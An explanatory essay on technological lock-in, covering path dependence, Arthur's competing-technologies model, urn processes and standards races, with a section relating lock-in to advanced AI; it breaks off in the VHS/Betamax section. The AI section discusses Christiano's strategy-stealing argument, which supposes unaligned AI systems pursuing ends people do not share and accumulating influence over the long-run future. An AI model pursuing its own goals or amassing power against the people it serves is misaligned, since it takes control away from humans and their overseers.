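# Increasing Returns and Technological Lock-In: Do Early Technical Choices Narrow the Options of Later Generations?

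## What does it mean for a technology to be locked in?

A technology is locked in when a society keeps using it because no user would gain by giving it up alone. Economists and economic historians have studied lock-in since the 1980s, mostly through cases such as keyboards, video recorders and railways, and they disagree about how often it leaves people with a worse technology than they could have had. More recently, writers on the long-term future have used the term for a larger worry, that events around the arrival of advanced AI could settle the course of civilisation for a very long time.

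Railway gauge, the distance between the two rails, is a simple example. More than half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8.5 inches (1,435 mm). The economic historian Douglas Puffert traces it to a small group of mines near Newcastle in the north of England, where horses pulled coal carts along primitive tramways. The engineer George Stephenson had worked with that gauge there and kept it when he built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for many early lines. Passenger trains now run on it at 300 km/h. Engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge, and in the late nineteenth century a sizeable minority wanted a narrower one, so it is hard to attribute the gauge's success to its technical merits.

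A railway could send its wagons over another company's track only if the gauges matched, so new lines nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they joined, whatever their own engineers preferred. Each new line then made that gauge more attractive to the next. Economists use the term *increasing returns to adoption* when a technology becomes cheaper, better or more useful to the next adopter as more people adopt it. Sometimes this happens because makers learn from experience to build the technology better or more cheaply. With railway gauge, it happened mainly because users gained from being compatible with one another. This kind of increasing return is called a *network effect*.

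A gauge's *installed base* is the track, rolling stock and trained staff already committed to it. To change gauge, a railway has to move its rails, convert or replace its wheels, and either persuade the neighbouring lines to do the same or lose the through traffic. All of this, including the persuasion, is the *switching cost*.

The gauge is also an example of *path dependence*, meaning that the outcome depends on the order of past events as well as on present costs, tastes and knowledge. Stephenson's rivals for the Liverpool and Manchester contract proposed a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert thinks that if they had won, the world's railways would have turned out differently, perhaps very differently.

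*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), the paper that brought the idea to most economists' attention, describes a path-dependent sequence as one in which remote events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome. *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (David, 2000) restates this in terms of probability. A system that moves at random from state to state is *ergodic* if, after long enough, the chance of finding it in any particular state is the same wherever it began. Its history then no longer matters. But if the system has two states that it can enter but never leave, it will end up in one of them, and which one depends on the route it happened to take. David's path-dependent processes are those that, like this second system, remain affected by their history.

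### Why durable equipment is not enough

Some old technologies persist because old equipment lasts. An owner will sensibly keep an obsolete machine as long as running it costs less than buying and running a better one, since the money spent on the old machine is gone either way. Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, and it ends when the machine wears out. None of the track or rolling stock built to Stephenson's gauge in the early nineteenth century is still in use, yet the gauge is. If durable equipment were the only thing keeping it in place, railways could have reconsidered it several times by now, as the equipment wore out.

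David's explanation depends on three conditions, which he worked out for the typewriter but which apply equally well to railways. One is *technical interrelatedness*, which means that the parts of the system have to fit each other. Wheels and rails wear out at different times. Whoever replaces the wheels must buy ones that fit the existing rails, and when the rails are replaced later, the new ones must fit the new wheels. Railways almost never replace everything at once, so the gauge carries over from each set of equipment to the next.

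*Economies of scale* in shared use also contribute to lock-in. As more people join the same system, the cost to each user falls or the benefit rises, which is the network effect again. This is why a single railway that could replace all its own equipment at once would still hesitate to choose a new gauge.

The remaining condition is *quasi-irreversibility of investment*. Money and effort put into one system do not transfer cheaply to another, though conversion is usually possible at some price, hence the "quasi". David counts skills as investment along with machines, and in his account of the typewriter the skills mattered more. By the 1890s manufacturers could change keyboard layouts fairly cheaply, but retraining typists who had learned to touch-type on one layout was expensive, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. (Whether the resulting layout was a bad one is a separate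 dispute.) Typists retire, just as rails wear out, but their skill is replaced in kind because beginners learn on the layout that offices own, and offices buy the layout that typists know.

In Puffert's account, quasi-irreversible investment makes switching costly, while interrelatedness and shared use make gradual change impractical and rapid change expensive to organise. For example, a railway that converted a tenth of its track to a new gauge each year would have its network split between two gauges for most of a decade.

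### Two meanings of lock-in

Economists call a technology locked in when it stays in use because no adopter would gain by being the only one to switch. David describes lock-in as a system entering the region around a stable equilibrium, which it leaves only if some outside force or shock moves it. The equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, in which each user is doing the best they can given what all the others are doing.

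An example with invented numbers shows what can keep people on an old system. Suppose the old system and a new one are each worth 2 to somebody who uses it alone. Sharing the old system with everyone adds 8, sharing the new one with everyone adds 12, and converting costs 1. While everyone is on the old system, each person gets 2 + 8 = 10. Somebody who moves alone gets 2 − 1 = 1. If everyone moves, each person gets 2 + 12 − 1 = 13. They would all be better off moving together, but nobody has a reason to go first.

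If *p* is the share of the others who have already moved, moving becomes worthwhile when

2 + 12*p* − 1 > 2 + 8(1 − *p*),

which works out at *p* > 0.45. Until 45 per cent of the others have gone, the rest stay where they are. Free conversion would lower that threshold only to 40 per cent, so in this example the price of new equipment does rather little of the work and the need to move together does most of it. If conversion cost 5 instead, moving together would leave each person with 9, and they would be right to stay. The old system is locked in at all three prices. The word describes how stable the outcome is and leaves open whether anyone should regret it.

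David insists that a system can lock in to the best available outcome, to one that is as good as any other (such as driving on the left), or to one that everybody would have wished to avoid. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of the idea, use the term more narrowly, for cases in which users stay with a technology even though they know they would be better off switching together, after all the costs of the move. David replies that sensible people would not remain in such a position for long, so this definition makes lock-in rare from the outset.

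The other meaning comes from writing on advanced AI. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider what might follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. They say a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities still having a non-trivial chance. They are most concerned with the values that powerful actors hold.

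Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on whether present actions can affect the very long run, calls this the best definition its author knows. It rejects a more obvious definition, a state that nobody can escape, because that would exclude rulers who have a firm grip on a society and could change its course at any time but won't, which is one of the central cases the term should cover. A locked-in society can also keep changing. If the United States or China became the dominant power after the arrival of superintelligent AI, its system of government might change a great deal over the centuries, and it could still matter enormously which of the two countries it had been. So broad a definition is imprecise. "Notable" uncertainty and "significant" reduction are matters of judgement, and Forethought accepts that lock-in of this sort is basically a large amount of predictable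 path dependence.

Some of this literature defines lock-in slightly differently. Formation Research's *What is lock-in* surveys the alternatives and counts any feature of the world that stays stable for a long time as locked in, which includes the Great Wall of China. It lists the lock-in of technologies such as the QWERTY keyboard separately, as an analogy.

Economic lock-in is only an analogy for the larger idea that early choices narrow the options of later generations, which we can call *long-run lock-in*. The standard railway gauge is locked in by the economists' test, because no railway gains by switching away from it on its own, but it has hardly narrowed what civilisation might become. Long-run lock-in also does not require a coordination problem, since a single ruler who never changes course would be enough. So a well-documented case of a keyboard or gauge lasting a century is not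 by itself evidence that later generations have fewer options. Anyone arguing from one to the other has to show a link, for instance that the technology determines who holds power, or that the cost of leaving it grows faster than people's ability to pay.

### Closed options and expensive ones

An option is closed when no amount of money or agreement will bring it back, as with an extinct species. It is expensive when people could still adopt it but would need new equipment, retraining, or a way to get everybody to move. Most cases of technological lock-in are of the expensive kind, and the economists who developed the idea mostly say so. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur 1989), the main theoretical paper on the subject, describes a locked-in path as "not easy to change by standard tax or subsidy policies". David found nobody in the literature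 who held that a government could never undo such an outcome. Undoing it might cost society more than it was worth, but he treats that as a different claim from its being infeasible.

Spain, for example, could convert its railways to match those of France, but when Puffert wrote, the estimated cost was about $5 billion and Spain had not paid it. The undersized coal wagons on Britain's railways, which the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked in 1915, lasted until after the Second World War, when the state took over both the mines and the railways, ending the scattered ownership that had protected the wagons. Sometimes a new invention ends the lock-in. David's example is microwave transmission, which from the 1950s undermined the regulatory regime around the American telephone industry and eventually led to the break-up of AT&T.

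Having only expensive options can still do harm. David gives the example of computer code that was at risk of failing when the year 2000 arrived. Programmers had to repair the software people had installed, even if other programs and data formats that nobody had adopted might have been trivial to modify. David suggests that some of the spending on repairs, which economists would ordinarily count as productive investment, was the deferred cost of regrettable decisions made in haste.

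He also observes that getting existing users to move together is a different problem from coordinating with people who do not exist yet and so cannot take part in the early choice. These later generations inherit the installed base and the cost of changing it. If they cannot raise enough money to cover that cost, an option that is open in principle will be closed to them in practice, so the distinction between the two is less firm than the definitions suggest.

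### Why the question arises for AI

One hopeful argument about advanced AI depends on switching costs staying low. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) starts from the possibility that some powerful AI systems will be unaligned, meaning they pursue ends people do not share. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a matching strategy that would win them a similar amount of influence. For example, if an unaligned AI finds a clever way to make money, an aligned AI can do the same for the people it serves.

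The aligned AI is meant to gather *flexible influence*, meaning resources and power that its holders can later use for whatever ends they choose. The flexibility is essential because most people don't yet know what they want, unlike an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips (the stock example). People need time to work that out, and in the meantime their AI systems have to gather resources and power without knowing what they will be used for. In a comment under the essay, Christiano phrases the instruction to such a system as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want".

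Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true, only close enough to reason from, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. One is that people and AI might save at different rates. If unaligned AI holds 1 per cent of the world's resources and devotes all of it to influencing the future, while people hold the other 99 per cent and devote a tenth of their share, the AI might end up with about 10 per cent of the influence. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, argues in the comments that even a fair share of flexible influence may not be enough for a good outcome, depending on what the universe and human values are like.

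Technological lock-in bears on the same weak point, though it is not among the eleven. Money in a bank is about the most flexible form of influence. Power stations and chip factories are much less flexible, and an economy that is growing very fast turns a lot of money into them. Suppose that people finish deliberating and find that what they want calls for different equipment, standards or skills. Switching then uses up some of the influence that their AI systems had been saving for them. If the option they want has closed altogether, they may be unable to pursue it even if they hold most of the world's resources.

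Christiano gives a reason to expect lock-in to do little harm in the very long run. He thinks present actions barely change which long-term outcomes are achievable, since that depends mostly on distant stars that nobody can yet influence. Short of extinction, what people do now mainly changes how much weight different preferences will carry. On that view, a badly chosen power system matters little over millions of years, but it could still be a heavy burden for the generations who live with it and could affect whose preferences gain weight in the meantime. An AI with settled goals can build for them from the start. People who are still deciding must either keep their equipment general, which tends to cost more, or specialise now and pay to convert later. The size of that handicap depends on how high switching costs are in practice.

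## How can small early events decide which technology prevails?

Copying explains why Stephenson's gauge kept spreading once many lines used it, but not how one option first gets ahead when several are open and none is clearly better. For a long time economists could not explain this. In 1890 Alfred Marshall considered firms that all have increasing returns and supposed that the market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", but he could not determine from his theory which firm that would be.

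In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist Brian Arthur (1983) studies the question by following a market one adopter at a time. He begins with an island where cars arrive at about the same time and no driver cares which side of the road to use. At first there is a good deal of randomness in which side drivers choose, but then one side happens to get far enough ahead that everyone else adopts it. A dog running into the road at the right moment might have determined which side prevailed. Knowing the drivers' preferences would not have helped anyone predict the result, and it would be a mistake to attribute it afterwards to the merits of driving on the left.

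Arthur writes in *Increasing Returns* that four leading journals rejected his paper over six years before the *Economic Journal* published it in 1989. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, Scott Page counts more than 13,000 citations of the paper. The idea of increasing returns goes back to Adam Smith. But Kenneth Arrow, in his foreword to Arthur's book (1994), considers Arthur's work distinctive because it studied a process unfolding over time in which random deviations could affect the long run.

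### A race between two technologies

Two technologies, A and B, are replacing an obsolete one. Each adopter keeps the old machine until it fails, then has to buy A or B straight away and stay with it. Half the adopters are R-agents, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-agents, who naturally prefer B, perhaps because the two groups work in different conditions. An adopter's return also depends on how many people have already chosen each technology, written n_A and n_B.

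| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-agent | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-agent | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

The natural preferences mean that a_R is larger than b_R, and b_S is larger than a_S. The numbers r and s are the amounts each earlier adoption adds to the payoff, so returns are increasing when both are positive.

An outside observer knows all of this except when each old machine will fail, and so does not know the order in which people will buy. To the observer, the next buyer is equally likely to be an R or an S. These unknown timings are the "small events" of the model. Arthur claims only that they are too fine-grained for the observer's model to include, not that they are fundamentally random.

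Now put in some numbers, which Puffert adapts from Arthur's 1989 article. The technology an adopter naturally prefers pays 10 when nobody has used it yet, the other pays 8, and each earlier adoption adds 0.1. In the beginning R-agents buy A and S-agents buy B. A's lead, d = n_A − n_B, therefore goes up or down by one with each purchase, like a running score of coin tosses. But an S-agent gives up B once A's extra users outweigh the natural preference:

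a_S + s·n_A > b_S + s·n_B, which means d > (b_S − a_S)/s.

In the same way, an R-agent gives up A when

d < −(a_R − b_R)/r.

With a natural preference of 2 and returns of 0.1, these limits are +20 and −20, assuming that buyers who value A and B equally choose the leader. When A's lead reaches 20, S-agents start buying A as well. From then on every purchase lengthens the lead and makes A more attractive, so no later buyer has a reason to choose B. The lead is a random walk until it reaches this limit, which is called an absorbing barrier.

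Someone looking at sales figures would notice little at that point. If A reaches it on the 400th purchase, A has 210 users and B has 190, which gives A a share of 52.5 per cent. After another 400 purchases, all of them A, its share is 76 per cent.

### The odds, and how long the race lasts

Gamblers know this as the problem of ruin, in which two players bet on a fair coin until one of them has no money left. It can be solved in a few lines. Let *u* be the distance up to the barrier where A wins, *v* the distance down to the barrier where B wins, and *p* the chance that A wins. The theory of random walks guarantees that one of the barriers will be reached eventually. Since the coin is fair, the average final lead over many races must equal the starting lead of zero, so

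*p*·*u* − (1 − *p*)·*v* = 0, and therefore *p* = *v*/(*u* + *v*).

Substituting *u* = (b_S − a_S)/s and *v* = (a_R − b_R)/r gives

chance that A wins = s(a_R − b_R) / [s(a_R − b_R) + r(b_S − a_S)].

A similar argument gives the average number of purchases before lock-in. In a fair walk, the square of the lead grows by one per step on average, so this number equals the average squared lead at lock-in, which is *u* × *v*.

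In the example, A and B are equally likely to win, and lock-in takes 400 adoptions on average. Half the races finish within about 300 adoptions, but about 6% are still undecided after 1,000. If the R-agents' preference for A doubles from 2 to 4, they keep choosing A until B leads by 40, and A's chance of winning rises to two-thirds. The average race then lasts 800 adoptions.

Halving the return to 0.05 doubles the distance to both barriers and so quadruples the average wait for lock-in, to 1,600. *Competing Technologies* (2010), a simulation study of the same model, shows this effect. Every run locked in when each adoption added 0.01, but when each added 0.005, a population of 10,000 adopters often finished without lock-in. Lock-in is certain in the limit, but it may not happen within the life of a real market.

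The even split between R-agents and S-agents also matters a great deal. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix that treats the race as a Markov chain (a process in which the next step depends only on the present state), gives the formula for unequal numbers. In the example with barriers at ±20, the formula gives A a 69 per cent chance of winning if 51 per cent of arrivals are R-agents, and a 98 per cent chance if 55 per cent are. Halving the return raises A's chance at 51 per cent to 83 per cent, because the race lasts longer and the majority has more time to affect the result. Small events therefore have a strong influence on the outcome only when tastes are almost balanced or the barriers are close.

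### Three kinds of returns, four tests

Arthur compares increasing returns with the two cases economists were used to. Under constant returns (r and s both zero), R-agents always buy A and S-agents always buy B. The lead still wanders, typically by about 100 after 10,000 purchases, but that moves market share only half a percentage point from an even split, and the split tends to fifty-fifty. Under diminishing returns (r and s both negative), each adoption makes a technology worse for the next user. Hydroelectric power is his usual example, since the good dam sites go first. If each adoption lowered the payoff by 0.1, R-agents would switch to B once A led by 20. The barriers would then push the lead back towards zero instead of absorbing it, and the market would again split evenly.

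Arthur asks four questions about each case. The outcome is *efficient* if people never passed over better options along the way. Fellman, Groothuis and colleagues, in *Dynamic Modeling of Competing Technology Designs, Pricing and Consumer Dynamics* (2007), restate the version in Arthur's later book, which requires that the less-used technology would not have given a higher payoff if developed equally far. The outcome is *flexible* if a small change in the payoffs, such as a modest tax or subsidy, can always alter some later choices. It is *predictable* if market shares get ever closer to a forecast that an observer can make in advance. It is *ergodic* if the order in which adopters arrive does not affect the final shares.

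| | Constant returns | Diminishing returns | Increasing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Flexible | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Predictable | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ergodic | Yes | Yes | No |

Constant returns fail the test of flexibility because a very small subsidy cannot overcome anybody's fixed preference. Increasing returns pose a more troublesome problem, because the subsidy needed to change a buyer's choice grows with the leading technology's lead. Suppose A is 100 ahead and a government wants the next buyer to take B. An R-agent gets 2 more from A by natural preference and another 10 from A's extra users, so the subsidy has to be 12. An S-agent needs 10 − 2 = 8. Each further purchase of A adds 0.1 to both figures. To bring the lead back down to 20, the government would have to subsidize 80 purchases of B in a row, at a total cost of about 480.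 Starting from a lead of 200, it would have to spend almost 2,000, because the total rises roughly with the square of the lead. Even after that spending, A would be close to winning again.

An observer can be sure that one technology will take the market, and can work out the odds, but cannot forecast which one it will be, however good the information on costs and tastes. Arthur suspects that this sets a theoretical limit on economic forecasting, much as the smallest eddies limit weather forecasts.

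### When later users would have chosen differently

Arthur only briefly mentions the version of the model that is most interesting for a question about later generations, although he thinks it is the most common in real life. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and then the conditions change. His examples are FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s, and the American colour television system, both adopted for sound engineering reasons. In the model, a run of R-agents comes first and all later arrivals are S-agents.

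With the numbers used so far, 21 R-agents are enough to lock in A. The first S-agent to arrive would then get a payoff of 8 + 2.1 = 10.1 from A and 10 from the untried B, so this S-agent buys A, as does everyone who follows, however many of them would naturally have preferred B.

But later S-agents may not have lost anything by choosing A. If they had all chosen B instead, the first would have received a payoff of 10, the second 10.1, and so on, each 0.1 less than from A. The benefit of the 21 earlier adoptions of A slightly outweighs their preference for B. They are worse off only compared with a history in which the first 21 people had bought B. As long as both technologies improve at the same rate, an S-agent who follows the crowd makes the right choice for S-agents as a group.

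That changes if the neglected technology would have improved faster. A second payoff table in Arthur's 1989 article, which Puffert reproduces, has only one kind of adopter.

| Earlier adoptions of the technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 31 |

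The first buyer compares a payoff of 10 from A with 4 from B and chooses A. The second compares 10.1 with 4 and does the same. A's payoff keeps rising as more people buy it, while B's stays at 4 because nobody buys it. The ninety-first buyer gets 19 from A, but would have got 31 from B if all the earlier buyers had chosen B. Chance plays no part in this version. Every buyer is fully informed about what is on sale and chooses sensibly, yet the outcome is poor because those who could have developed B would have taken the loss while others gained.

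At equal levels of use, B's payoff exceeds A's after 30 adoptions, but its total payoff makes up for the early losses and equals A's only at the sixty-first adopter. Over the first 100 adopters, A yields a total of 1,495, while B would have yielded 1,885. To choose B, the first buyer would have had to give up 6, more than half of what A offered, mostly for the benefit of people who had not yet come to market.

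Arthur concludes from this that historians should be careful about explaining a technology's success by its superior qualities. Under increasing returns, it may be superior because it won, since use is what improved it. In his example, petrol cars gained their decisive edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam cars of the day. Large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol, and their production runs magnified the lead. Arthur cites later engineering studies, including one for NASA in 1970, which suggested that a steam car could have matched the ordinary car on weight and fuel cost. He also warns against relying too heavily on such claims, which compare an engineer's estimate for a steam car with a petrol engine that people had already spent seventy years improving.

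Clocks are a clearer example, because neither direction of the hands is better than the other. Some early clocks ran anticlockwise, including the 1433 clock in Florence cathedral, but such clocks disappeared after about 1550.

### The urn

A simpler model isolates the effect of going first. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The mathematician George Pólya used this scheme to model the spread of infectious disease. In a market, each draw represents a new customer who copies the choice of an earlier customer picked at random.

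The share of red balls is certain to settle down to some limit, but the limit itself is random. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the full theorem. If the urn starts with *a* red and *b* black balls, the long-run share *x* of red follows a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

*x*^(*a*−1) · (1 − *x*)^(*b*−1).

If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share of red is equally likely, so the share is as likely to settle near 3 per cent as near 50 per cent.

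The chance of drawing a particular sequence with *k* reds in *n* draws is *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, whatever the order of the colors. There are *n*!/[*k*!(*n* − *k*)!] such sequences, so the total chance of drawing *k* reds is the product of the two, 1/(*n* + 1), which is the same for every possible *k*. After two draws, for example, two reds, two blacks and one of each all have a chance of one-third.

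The first draw moves the red share from a half to either a third or two-thirds, while the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point. A larger starting stock also reduces the effect of chance. An urn that starts with ten balls of each colour ends up between 29 and 71 per cent red in 95 per cent of cases.

In Pólya's urn, one colour rarely ends up with almost all the balls, because new customers choose each colour only in proportion to its current share. To gain a monopoly, the leader has to attract a larger share of new customers than it already holds. Arthur worked on a more general urn that allows this with the mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski, and others had found it independently a few years earlier. In Franchini's (2025) review, *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, the chance of adding a black ball can be any smooth enough function of the current black share.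 The share settles only at a point where this chance equals the share, and only if the chance is lower than the share just above that point and higher than the share just below it.

In one version of the model, each new customer asks three earlier customers, picked at random, what they bought and goes with the majority. If a product has 60 per cent of the market, the next customer buys it with a probability of 64.8 per cent, so its share tends to rise. An even split is a possible equilibrium, but any small departure from it grows, and in the limit one product takes the whole market. Pemantle notes that the same can happen when one technology has a built-in advantage, provided the curve relating market share to the probability of purchase keeps its general shape, so the inferior technology may gain the monopoly.

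Chance matters most near the start. Franchini shows that in a very large market, once a fixed fraction of the eventual customers have chosen, the market share at that point almost completely determines how it changes afterwards.

### What the model leaves out

Nobody owns, prices or promotes the technologies in Arthur's paper, and he explicitly excludes patented techniques. If someone owned B in the second table, they might sell it below cost to early buyers and recover the money later. His critics raise this possibility as one of their main objections.

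Arthur's buyers also look only at the past. Each machine keeps the design it had on the day of purchase, so later adoptions neither help nor harm its owner, and nobody can wait for a better version. This describes buying a steam engine fairly well, but it suits a keyboard or a telephone network much less, because their value depends on who joins afterwards. Arthur guessed that foresight would usually make lock-in more likely, because a belief about which standard will win can be self-fulfilling even when there is little basis for it. *Technology adoption in an OLG model with forward-looking agents* (2011) reaches the opposite result. In its overlapping-generations model, forward-looking users benefit from a technology throughout their lives and payoffs vary at random. No technology becomes dominant in the long run, whether or not the rivals are compatible.

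The third assumption is that returns keep rising forever. Suppose instead that each technology in the worked example stops improving after its hundredth adoption, so that users can add at most 10 to either payoff. Once both technologies have more than 80 users, these additions can never differ by as much as 2, so R-agents stay with A, S-agents stay with B, and the two technologies share the market permanently. This happens in about three races out of four. In the rest, one technology pulls 20 users ahead early enough to shut the other out. If improvement stopped after 15 adoptions, no one would ever abandon their natural preference and lock-in would be impossible. Arthur makes the general point that when learning runs out, the situation comes to resemble constant returns and both technologies can survive.

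He also did not think that every technology has increasing returns. He expected most ways of generating power to run into diminishing returns eventually and to share the market fairly predictably. In cotton spinning, two machines, the ring and the mule, coexisted until the 1920s because the mule could handle a wider range of cotton and manufacturers had access to different qualities.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts his equation to people who hand work to AI. A delegator's payoff is P_A(n_A)/C_A + r·n_A, where P_A is the quality of the result, C_A is the effort it takes, and r·n_A is the gain from doing as others do. Quality falls as more people delegate, because uncaught errors spread. If r is large enough, delegating can keep getting more attractive to each person even as the results get worse. The model assumes that quality declines, so it illustrates how this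 could happen but is not evidence that it does.

### Paying for the paths not taken

Where returns are diminishing, Arthur usually advises leaving the market alone, because the better technology or mix of technologies will emerge. Where returns are increasing, that outcome is not assured, and supporting whichever technology has fallen behind is hard to get right. For example, if a government wants to keep both road and rail viable, a small subsidy to the weaker one does nothing, while a large one may shift the whole market to it and drive out the other.

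He considers giving pioneers a right to compensation from later users, much like a patent. If the right covers only a narrow design, latecomers can easily get around it. If it covers a whole technology, such as steam propulsion, it discourages everyone else from exploring that technology. He also suggests that a public authority pay people to adopt and explore promising but less popular paths. Where a government already knows what it wants, it should push the process in that direction from the start.

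The second payoff table shows how much the timing of a subsidy matters. Before anyone has bought A, the first buyer of B needs a subsidy of 6 and the next needs 5.7. After twenty subsidised buyers, B's payoff reaches 10 and it can compete without a subsidy. The programme costs 63 in total. If the authority waits until A has 100 users and a payoff of 20, it must subsidise 54 buyers, at a total cost of about 435.

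Arthur acknowledged that exploring many unknown paths is expensive and that a technology's eventual returns may be hard to discover, as was evident in the debate over solar subsidies when he wrote. At the point where 63 would be enough to launch B, people can observe only that A returns 10 and B returns 4.

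## How do expectations, sponsors and converters shape a standards race?

Sponsors and forward-looking buyers, both missing from Arthur's model, can change which technology wins. Economists call an owner who invests in getting a technology adopted its *sponsor*. In Arthur's second table, an owner of technology B could easily recover the 63 it would cost to launch it. By the hundredth buyer, B would be worth 33.7 and A, still unused, would be worth 10, so the owner could charge more than 20 for B without losing the sale.

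### What buyers expect

Network effects are direct for telephones, but for computers they come through software, since more machines attract more software. For cars they come through repairs, and foreign makers sold fewer cars at first because buyers knew that few garages could service them. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) starts from examples like these. Buyers of a durable machine care how many other people will later own compatible ones, but they have to guess that number when they buy.

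In their model each buyer has a basic willingness to pay, which varies from person to person up to a maximum *a*, and will pay an extra *v*(*y*) for a product whose network they expect to have *y* users. If firms sell *z* units in all, firm *i* gets a price of

*p*ᵢ = *a* + *v*(*y*ᵢ) − *z*.

Each firm chooses how much to sell, taking buyers' expectations and its rivals' sales as given. With production costs set to zero, each firm's most profitable quantity equals its price. Katz and Shapiro count an outcome as an equilibrium only if networks reach the sizes buyers expected.

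More than one set of expectations can pass this test. For example, two firms might have identical products, with *a* = 10 and *v*(*y*) = 60*y*/(20 + *y*), values chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Sales of firm 1 | Sales of firm 2 | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 | Gain to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible, buyers expect firm 1 to dominate | 20 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 200 |
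| Incompatible, buyers expect equal networks | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Compatible | 15.5 | 15.5 | 240 | 240 | 480 |

In the first row, firm 2 would have to pay people 10 each to take its product, so it sells nothing and the buyers' belief in firm 1 comes true. Buyers could equally well have believed in firm 2, and the outcome doesn't depend on cost or quality.

If the products are compatible, there is only one equilibrium, and the total gain to firms and buyers rises from 600 to about 960. But a dominant firm 1's profit would fall from 400 to 240, so it has a strong reason to refuse. Katz and Shapiro find more generally that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society, while firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth.

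The same two economists added sponsors in *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities* (1986), which follows two technologies over two periods. If neither has a sponsor, the one that is better today has the advantage, much as in Arthur's second table. If only one has a sponsor, it may win even if it is inferior, because its owner can sell at a loss to early buyers and nobody will do the same for the rival. If both have sponsors, the one that will be better tomorrow has the advantage, partly because early buyers expect later ones to choose it. Sponsorship can therefore prevent the mistake in Arthur's table or cause one that a market without sponsors would have avoided.

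### Too little switching, and too much

Now suppose that 100 people already use an old standard. Each gets a benefit of 1 from every user of it, themselves included, so each has 100. A new standard works in the same way and adds 20. Anyone who switches alone falls from 100 to 21, but if they all switch, each has 120. With *k* people on the new standard, counting the person who is deciding, switching gives *k* + 20 and staying gives 101 − *k*. Switching therefore pays when

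*k* + 20 > 101 − *k*, or *k* > 40.5.

The critical mass is 41 users. If people look only at how many have already moved, somebody has to compensate the first 40 for moving. The first would need 79, the second 77, and so on down to 1 for the fortieth, for a total of 1,600.

A believable promise would be much cheaper. If a sponsor guarantees everyone who switches slightly more than 100, whatever the others do, everyone switches and the sponsor never has to pay.

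Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) that foresight alone can sometimes move everyone to a new standard. Suppose 100 people decide one after another, each seeing the earlier choices, and everybody knows that everybody prefers the new standard. If the first 99 have switched, the last will too. The ninety-ninth can work this out, and so can the ninety-eighth, and so on back to the first, who switches because the other 99 will follow.

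The argument fails when people are unsure what the others want. Suppose each person must decide without seeing the others' choices, and thinks that either all of them will switch or none will. Switching is then worthwhile only if the chance that they all switch is at least about 40 per cent. All 100 people may privately want the new standard and still keep the old one. Farrell and Saloner call this *excess inertia*, meaning that people switch less than would be best for the group. Talking beforehand eliminates it if they all want the same thing, but can make it worse if their preferences differ.

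The time a transition takes is another source of inertia. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, consider transitions that have to be gradual, in which early adopters bear most of the burden of being temporarily incompatible with everybody else. Suppose that in the example only one person can move each month. The first mover's benefit drops to 21 and takes 80 months to climb back to 100. Over the hundred months of the transition, the first mover gets a total benefit of 7,050 and the forty-first gets 8,610, so everybody would prefer to have forty others move before them.

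The opposite failure, *excess momentum*, arises because people who adopt a new standard ignore the losses of those who remain on the old one. Suppose 100 people own old machines they cannot replace, and 50 newcomers are free to choose. This time the new standard adds 120. The first newcomer gets 121 from it even if nobody else joins, against 101 from the old one, and so chooses the new one, as do the rest. Each newcomer ends up with 170 instead of the 150 they would have had if all had joined the old standard, a total gain of 1,000. But each of the 100 owners gets 100 instead of 150, a total loss of 5,000, so the switch causes a net loss of 4,000.

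Excess inertia makes later generations keep a standard they would gladly abandon if they could all switch together, while excess momentum lets them abandon one in a way that harms people who committed to it earlier. Which failure is more likely depends on who can still switch, what they know about each other and how long switching takes.

Farrell and Saloner show that a sponsor can keep a rival out permanently with a temporary price cut, because the users the cut attracts are still there when the price goes back up. A sponsor can also announce a product before it is ready, so that some buyers wait and the old standard's installed base stops growing.

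### VHS and Betamax

In a 1990 article, Arthur used the contest between the VHS and Betamax home video formats to illustrate increasing returns. As Puffert recounts it, rental shops stocked more films in whichever format had more users, and new buyers chose the format with more films to rent. Arthur also tentatively suggested that if Betamax had the better picture, as many people believed, the market had not made the best choice.

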